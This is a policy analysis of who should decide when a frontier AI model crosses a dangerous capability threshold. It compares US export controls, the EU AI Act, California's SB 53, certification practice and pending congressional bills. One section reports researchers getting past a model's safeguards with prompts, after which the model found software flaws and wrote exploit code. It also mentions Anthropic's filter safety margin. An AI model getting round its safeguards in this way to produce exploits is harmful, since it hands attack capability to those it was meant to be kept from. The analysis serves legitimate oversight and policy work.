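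The government has a good reason to keep the tasks secret. Hickok grants that publishing them would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect, and developers could also train on them. But these risks don't justify everything the government has withheld. Examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret until the exam. The NSA could similarly state how many attempts a model gets, what success rate counts as a crossing and how often it expects to be wrong, without revealing any flaws.

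The NSA's result can still be a measurement even though it is classified, because a second laboratory with security clearance might run the same tasks and get the same score. But the public cannot tell whether the director is applying a fixed protocol or weighing the evidence case by case.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced two models off the market by means other than the order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

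At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, describes threats of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

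**The trigger was a reported way around safeguards.** Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's protections, and that the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. No official announced that either model had crossed a capability threshold, and the threshold under the executive order was not due until August.

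Other laboratories could repeat this kind of test. Anthropic did, and found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

So the disagreement was about what the result meant, and much of it was about which baseline to use. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models already on sale and found no uplift. The administration might have compared Fable 5 with working safeguards to Fable 5 with failed ones. Anthropic itself said the model behind those safeguards finds and exploits flaws better than any other, so an official could reasonably worry that people who had got a trivial result past the safeguards would get a serious one next.

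Anthropic answered that the bypass had reached only its "safety margin". The company sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak (a way of getting past safeguards) can unlock some of those before it unlocks anything dangerous. This is a guard band applied to safeguards instead of test scores. Anthropic also reported that testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. This is substantial evidence, but all of it comes from the company whose product was at stake, and failed attempts cannot prove that later ones will also fail.

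Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains, but it had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

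Someone could try to estimate the risk of diversion, but calling it unacceptable requires a judgment about how much risk the country should bear, and the regulation leaves that judgment to the department. Lutnick named military intelligence users in China and Russia as the concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

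The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the fear about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the public record, but it is more doubtful about the directive's legal basis. The department had not previously applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

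Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy do review applications for export licences, so imposing the licence requirement took less agreement within the government than an ordinary licence application does.

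Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for that. Neither published an evaluation. By then, the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models, according to news coverage that Hickok cites.

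### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote, in a letter obtained for the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

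Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms on ordinary programming. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's letter of 30 June also lists commitments by Anthropic to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity.

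Nothing in the public account suggests that the underlying model changed between 12 and 30 June. A test of its hacking ability without safeguards would have given the same result on both dates, so no capability threshold could explain why the government restricted the model on the first date and released it on the second. A test of the safeguards could explain part of the change, since the bypass worked before the new filter was added and almost never worked afterwards. The promises about future releases are terms of a settlement, and an engineer can't measure whether a company has cooperated enough.

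The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, another law firm, notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. In the EPA's lead case, the agency had set out its findings, so courts could ask whether the evidence gave the agency a rational basis. Here the government has published no findings to review.

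### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were under these controls, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch.

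OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview for partners whose names it had given to the government. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told followers that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July the administration gave the go-ahead for general release.

The officials cited security concerns, but neither they nor OpenAI identified a threshold that GPT-5.6 had crossed in June and was below in July. No law or order required the company to comply. Formally, OpenAI made a voluntary decision after talking to the government, and outsiders can't tell what finding, if any, the decision depended on.

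### Voluntary framework or licensing system

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The administration sets standards that it doesn't publish, decides who gets early access, and has in effect approved the release of particular models. A company that has watched Anthropic lose two products overnight is unlikely to refuse a request. The think tank has long opposed the president, but his opponents are not the only ones to use the phrase. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

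The government says the framework is voluntary, and the order supports that position. Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns that gaps would open if major developers declined to take part.

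The export controls don't strictly contradict that clause, though the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. The clause limits what officials may do under section 3, and Lutnick relied on export law, which the clause doesn't mention. But this reading makes the assurance much less valuable to a developer, because an official who can't demand a licence under the order can still demand one under another law, as happened ten days later.

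Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. He was describing a scheme with penalties for staying outside it, which is not purely voluntary. The critics have weaker evidence about how the system has worked since August, when the framework took its final form. OpenAI informed the administration about Astra that month, apparently voluntarily, and no comparable export control has come to light since June.

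Calling this "licensing" is also generous, because a licensing board normally works from published criteria, gives reasons and hears appeals. If developers do in practice need the government's consent, the officials who grant it have not committed to doing any of these things. Anthropic argued in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

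### Europe's presumption

The European Union chose a public numerical threshold. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Articles 51 and 52 determine which models qualify.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". This wording describes testing, but the Act defines such capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Like "state-of-the-art" in the American framework, the definition compares a model with other models and names no particular danger.

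Because that is hard to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train it. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. With 5 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

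Two engineers with the same training records should reach nearly the same figure, so this is the closest any of these laws comes to a measured threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. But because the threshold measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do, the Act then lets the provider present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

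The presumption therefore works like a cannot-rule-out finding. The burden of proof is on the provider, who has to show the Commission that a model above the threshold is not dangerous. The drafters accepted more false alarms so that there would be fewer false clearances, and they made that choice publicly, before they knew which models it would affect.

A model below the compute threshold can still be placed in the category. Suppose a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the small model is excellent at writing exploits. The presumption would not apply, but the Commission may still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions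 for the category.

The Commission then has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered users. The annex does not weight these criteria or set a pass mark for the benchmarks. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it. An increase in customers could therefore move a model closer to designation even if its capabilities stayed the same.

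Designation is therefore a decision by a public authority, with test results among the evidence. The EU has procedures around this decision that the American one lacks. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category, and a provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Six months after designation, a provider can also ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

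### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

Whether a provider may release a model depends on the duties that follow from putting it in the category, not on the classification alone. Most large developers meet these duties by signing a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. In its chapter on safety and security, developers agree to define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Developers must also explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable.

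They must also leave a safety margin, and the Code is more demanding here than most companies' own policies. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The experiments with computing budgets and harnesses revealed these errors, and the Amazon researchers' bypass would be an example of the last.

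The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A metrologist can calculate a guard band from the spread of repeated results, but that method doesn't work for prompts that no one has yet tried, so a developer has to choose a margin and defend it. Anthropic found this hard to do with the sixfold margin in its 2023 policy.

The developer first makes all these judgments about its own model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore replace a developer's judgment about acceptable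 risk with its own, which a laboratory that only repeated the developer's tests could not do.

### California holds developers to their own words

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds and sets none itself. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

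The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The numbers are exact, but nobody will observe harm on that scale before release, and lawyers argue over what "foreseeable" and "material" mean.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. She would have to prove that the company had broken its own rules or made a materially false statement about them or about the risk, but not that a model was dangerous. The law also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly and reasonably announced that its model was below a threshold would not be liable if the statement later proved wrong.

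This makes the wording of a framework more important than before, and it gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promised stronger protections for any model that solved half of a listed set of tasks, an investigator could detect a breach by running the tasks. If it promised them for any model that its leaders judged to be close to the threshold, the investigator would have to show that the leaders had not really made that judgment, or had ignored it.

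Even firm wording can leave room for argument. In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then continued some training and evaluation of the model, although its framework called for a halt at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. An investigator judging whether this was consistent with the framework would first have to decide whether a model that *might* have reached the level counts as one that has. More hacking tests could have shown what Astra was able to do, but not how to interpret the framework.

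### What the numbers in these laws decide

| Text | Words or figures that describe a test | Words that leave a choice | Who applies them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | "Benchmarking process", "assess" | "Should be designated", "as appropriate" | Director of the NSA |
| Export rule used in June | None | "Unacceptable risk" | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | 10²⁵ operations, "benchmarks" | "Exceptionally", "sufficiently substantiated" | European Commission |
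| EU Code of Practice | "Measurable" tiers | "Appropriate" margin, "acceptable" risk | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue | "Material" risk, thresholds the developer selects | The developer |

The figures in the European and Californian laws mostly determine who has to follow the rules. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which an accountant could check. None of the published texts specifies a number of successes, a success rate or a level of uplift at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further protection.

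Legislators had a practical reason to leave such numbers out. A statute can take years to amend, and developers have had to retire their tests much sooner.

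## Which institution should decide

Legislators who leave a numerical threshold out of a statute still have to name someone to set it. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed giving parts of the job to three different departments and to private examiners. Anthropic wanted the courts to make the final decision. These proposals rest on different, mostly unstated views of whether a threshold determination is a measurement.

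### What each answer asks of an institution

On the measurement view, the institution mainly needs competence. It should publish its methods so that rival laboratories can repeat its tests, and an accreditation body should inspect its staff and equipment, as happens with laboratories that test drinking water. A developer that disputes a result can ask for a retest. If three laboratories follow the same protocol and find 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 40, their close agreement settles the dispute. Voters don't need a say in who runs the laboratory, because its director makes no choices on their behalf.

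On the judgment view, those three laboratories have settled only one of several facts. An official still has to decide how much danger other people should bear, and in a democracy a statute must give her the authority to do so. She owes the losing side her reasons, a hearing (which can follow the decision in an emergency) and an appeal to someone else. A retest doesn't help a developer that accepts the score but thinks the official gave too little weight to the patients its model would help.

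On the mixed view, legislators can assign each step to an institution suited to it. They then have to specify what the testers give the decision-maker and how much of it the decision-maker may question. Product certifiers have worked under such rules for decades.

### How product certifiers divide the work

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for the vocabulary of conformity assessment, separates selection, determination, review, decision and attestation. Suppose a company wants a certificate for a bicycle helmet. Someone selects ten helmets and a test method, and a laboratory determines the peak acceleration inside each helmet when it hits an anvil. A reviewer considers whether the helmets came from ordinary production, whether the laboratory used the right anvil, and whether the results show what the helmet standard requires. Someone then decides whether the helmet passes. If it does,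 the certifier attests to this by issuing the certificate.

ISO/IEC 17065, which applies to organisations that certify products, bars anyone who took part in the testing from reviewing the results or making the certification decision. One person may do both the reviewing and the deciding. The certifier can hire an outside laboratory to do the testing, but it must make the decision itself and have a procedure for appeals. It can't certify products that it designs or makes. Another body, such as a standards committee or a legislature, usually sets the requirements that products must meet.

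A manufacturer can also declare that its own product complies. European law accepts such declarations for many ordinary goods but requires an outside body to assess pacemakers. AI developers' findings about their own models are declarations of this kind, although they are meant to prevent far greater harm than a faulty pacemaker could cause.

The certifiers' system doesn't fit AI perfectly. A reviewer can check helmet tests against a written method because a helmet has no hidden ability that a better-equipped laboratory might bring out. Someone reviewing a hacking evaluation has to judge whether the testers used enough computing, attempts and tools, and no standard defines how much is enough. That reviewer needs nearly as much skill as the testers, and few people with that skill work independently of developers and testers.

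Certifiers also withhold the certificate unless the evidence shows that the helmet meets the standard, and they never have to show that it is dangerous. The strict clearance rule for 40 hacking tasks works the same way. A government that must prove a model dangerous before it can act faces the opposite rule, and much of the disagreement among the American proposals is about which rule to adopt.

### Developers and the examiners they hire

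A developer knows its model better than anyone else. It can test throughout training, use a version that rarely refuses requests, and finish before launch. But it has a stake in the result and no mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the bills, argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". This objection is stronger against letting developers decide whether a model crossed the threshold than against letting them test it. Outsiders need a developer's access and know-how to bring out what a model can do, so a scheme that kept developers out of the testing would probably clear more models that had crossed the threshold.

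One alternative is to license private examiners. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the best case for this over simply funding CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to run the tests. It argues that "the tests don't exist yet" and that licensing would draw investment and talent into the science needed to develop them. Nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes such examiners, adds in a statement on Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules, which can't.

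Competition among auditors could also lower standards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Bullock was criticising a draft that would not require auditors to be licensed, but licensed auditors could face the same pressure because they also need customers.

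The risk of a false clearance depends on the terms on which developers hire examiners. Suppose each examiner has a 20% chance of clearing a model that is above the threshold, and their errors are independent. A developer that can hire three and publish only the most favourable report will get a false clearance 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If the developer must publish all three reports and any one of them can stop the model, the chance falls to 0.8% (0.2³). A law that licensed examiners without making developers disclose every one they had hired could therefore produce more false clearances than a single test by one laboratory.

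The argument that the tests don't exist yet also applies to licensing, because an official would have no firm standard to compare an applicant's methods with. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, addresses this by having each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. An Under Secretary of Commerce, advised by expert panels, could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. This is a reasonable way to start a profession, but two licensed examiners could use different tests and disagree about the same model.

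Developers may have to hire auditors before Congress settles which institution should decide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to do so.

### Government testers

A government institute has no sales to protect and can run the same tests on every company's models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private market built from scratch. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal role in testing, as Roll Call reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

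The existing institutes present themselves as testers and leave the decisions to others. When the British government founded AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025 and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. The international network both belong to began in 2024 as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025.

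The network's new name, which drops the word "safety", fits the measurement view. An institute that only measures can stay out of arguments about how much danger is acceptable, which helps it keep the trust of people on both sides. Those arguments still have to happen somewhere, and neither Britain nor the United States has created a regulator of frontier models to hear them.

The main objection to relying on these institutes is that developers can limit their access and governments can limit what they publish, as the administration has reportedly done with CAISI. If an institute can't publish, no rival can repeat its work, so its findings have few of the advantages claimed for measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that if models had to pass CAISI before release, the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An agency too small to test every model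 would either delay releases or approve models without adequate testing.

An institute may also need a statute to survive. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a close reading of the July FRONTIER text, cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 under an executive order to investigate major hacking incidents. The board's report on a breach at Microsoft identified the causes and changed behaviour. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating another breach. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would give CAISI a statutory basis. This would make CAISI harder to abolish, but no harder to pressure, because the Commerce Secretary would choose its director.

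The NSA, which now has the central role under Executive Order 14409, is probably the best-qualified government body to judge how well a model hacks. The main objection is that no outsider can catch its errors, so the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department name federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services and government agencies decide whether to authorise them.

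This proposal comes close to the certifiers' rule that testers should not decide. It would also be cheap, because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. The centres would be independent of the developers and could catch technical errors. But the NSA belongs to the department that funds them, and they might hesitate to contradict that department. The threshold would also stay classified, so the public would have to trust two bodies instead of one.

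### Regulators and courts

The judgment view most directly supports giving the decision to a licensing regulator. A regulator has statutory authority, it can publish its criteria and reasons, and people can appeal its decisions. The main objection is that a company's approval would depend on officials' workload and goodwill as well as on the evidence.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have the Energy Department run an approval system for advanced AI models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that no one could sell such a model across state lines until it met the bill's safety criteria. The bill's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists among its purposes ensuring that regulatory decisions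 rest on "empirical testing". Tests could show whether a model meets a criterion, but someone would still have to decide how strict the criterion should be.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead of models. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, describes a framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. The government could then impose safety rules on a company without finding that any of its models had crossed a threshold. This avoids the measurement problem, but it also covers companies with harmless products, and exempting them was a main reason for having capability thresholds.

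Courts are independent of the president, hear both sides and explain their decisions. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a dangerous model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside examiners, so a judge would have to decide for herself whether a test harness had limited a model's performance. In the nuclear waste case, by contrast, the Supreme Court deferred to the expert agency.

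The draft also directs the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it doesn't direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the formula for the cut-off probability, this is like counting the harm of a false alarm but not of a false clearance. If the court ignored the harm of a false clearance entirely, the cut-off would be 100% and it would never block a model. A judge probably wouldn't go that far, since the petition would be about the danger, but the wording favours the developer.

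Courts could also rule after the fact. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that pairs a power to block models with a duty of care. Under a duty of care, a court normally decides after an accident whether the company took reasonable precautions. By then it has evidence of actual harm, which testers lack before release. Such a ruling comes too late to be the only safeguard against a catastrophe that kills thousands, though the prospect of paying damages might make developers more careful beforehand.

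### The proposals compared

The most serious contenders in early December were three bills: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The table compares them with three other proposals.

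| Proposal | Who sets the line | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with no binding federal safety standards | Developers, with licensed private verifiers checking the largest | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
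| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody in government, since the Commerce Department could never set standards | Examiners who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Safety criteria under the bill | Energy Department, with help from third parties | Energy Department, until the model meets the criteria |
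| Federation of American Scientists | National security agencies, as under the executive order | Federally funded research centres | Nobody, since the order's scheme is voluntary |

None of these proposals is law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Lori Trahan, the bill's co-author, has since revised it without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

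The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have private companies decide a policy question. Licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $40 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. If the verifier estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model is acceptable, but at 10% the expected loss is $100 billion and the model is unacceptable. Two models with identical hacking ability and safeguards could also get different results because only one is good at discovering drugs.

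Weighing benefits against risks may well be the right way to decide whether to allow a model. But it is the part of the decision that most needs public authority, and the bill gives it to an organisation that a developer has hired. Obernolte promises "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but a developer could not tell from the bill's rule what score would prevent its model from being allowed.

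The same bill limits the power to block much more carefully. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the July procedure. A verifier who determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts up to 90 days, and can continue only with a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. These provisions include nearly everything the judgment view requires, and most of them were missing from the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

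The SAFE AI Act draft is the strictest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and could require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

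The same department would write the standards, do the testing and block the model. The Federation of American Scientists objected to the NSA having two of these roles, and the objection applies here too. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a single organisation to test and decide if different people do each, so the sponsors could meet that rule without creating another agency. They would also have to keep evaluators from growing too close to the companies where they work. For this reason, the US nuclear regulator moves the inspectors it stations at reactors to another site after some years.

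### Who has to prove what

For a model in the uncertain range, the choice between these bills could matter more than the choice of tester. If the MONITOR regulator followed the certifiers' rule, it would refuse to approve the model that solved 18 of 40 tasks, because the result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. Under the July FRONTIER text, that model would stay on sale, because the Secretary has to justify any order and the result doesn't show that the model is above the threshold. The bills would differ in this way for every score from 14 to 26. Both leave much of the checking to private organisations, so the difference comes from who bears the burden of proof.

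The FRONTIER Act would also require the Secretary to find that a catastrophic risk is present or impending. A capability test alone could not establish this, because the risk also depends on who has the model and what they are likely to do with it. As in the benzene case, a finding like OpenAI's in August, that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, would probably not have been enough for an order.

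Placing the burden of proof on developers isn't obviously better. Under an approval system, gaps in testing science keep models off the market, and those gaps grow as models reach the limits of the available tests. A regulator might respond by approving every model that isn't clearly dangerous, which would in effect put the burden back on the regulator without a vote by legislators.

### Dividing the seven steps

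If the mixed view is right, legislators could divide the seven steps of a threshold determination among the institutions roughly as follows.

| Step | Developer | Testing institute | Intelligence agency | Private examiner | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording the threshold | Comments | Advises on what tests can show | Advises on attackers | Comments | **Decides** | Checks against the statute |
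| 2. Choosing tests | Proposes | **Decides** | Supplies secret hacking tasks | Proposes | Names the attacker the tests must represent | – |
| 3. Eliciting ability | Gives access and shares methods | **Does the work** | Helps with hacking | Repeats it | Sets the attacker's assumed budget | – |
| 4. Estimating the result | Reports its own figure | **Does the work** | Helps with hacking | Repeats it | – | – |
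| 5. Choosing a decision rule | Comments | Calculates error rates | – | – | **Decides** | Checks against the statute |
| 6. Declaring the verdict | Responds to the evidence | Explains its results | – | – | **Decides, with reasons** | Hears appeals |
| 7. Attaching consequences | Carries them out | Tests the safeguards | Advises | Tests the safeguards | **Decides** | Hears appeals |

Private examiners have a smaller role here than in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills. There are about five developers, so one well-funded institute could test every important model, and examiners would be most useful as the rival laboratories that check its results. If Congress will not pay for such an institute, examiners could do the main testing in steps two to four, and the institute could repeat a sample of their work.

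Elicitation is the hardest step to assign, because running the tests takes technical skill, but the computing budget depends on what attacker is assumed. The regulator can settle this by specifying an attacker with, for example, $10,000 and three months, and the institute can convert those limits into a number of tokens and attempts. The two would have to revise the figures together every few months.

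Step six might need less judgment than the table implies if the regulator wrote an exact decision rule. Anyone could then apply the rule to the institute's result, and the institute could announce the verdict itself, as defenders of the measurement view hope. But a preset number clearly settled only one of the ten main cases that developers decided. A regulator would have the same problem when a model recalled answers from its training or cheated on the test, so it would need the power to depart from its own rule and a duty to explain each departure.

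Of the three bills, MONITOR comes closest to this division, because outside organisations would test and a regulator would approve. It would also give that regulator the most power over companies that have done nothing wrong.

### Policy choices that look like test results

If an institute chooses its own decision rule and reports only that a model is below the threshold, the people who bear the risk may never learn that anyone made a choice. Technical prestige makes this worse, because a legislator is less likely to dispute a laboratory's confidence interval than an official's view of how much danger is acceptable.

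A verdict is partly policy if it would change when the harm from a false clearance turned out to be ten times as large but the test data stayed the same. A count of 18 successes would stay the same, but a finding that the model is "below the threshold" would change, as would a verifier's finding that risk mitigation is "acceptable".

Institutes can guard against the danger by reporting test results without judging whether a model crossed the threshold, as AISI's founding terms suggest. The regulator would then explain in a separate document which decision rule it used and why. Outsiders could challenge the results by repeating the tests, and they could challenge the choice of rule by arguing about the stakes.

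Separating the test from the decision also protects the testers from pressure. When Reagan administration officials reassessed the evidence on formaldehyde, they changed the estimate of the risk instead of defending a more tolerant policy. An official who must publish her reasons separately from the test report has less need to pressure the laboratory, because she can say that she accepts the result and would allow the model anyway.

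### Favour and retaliation

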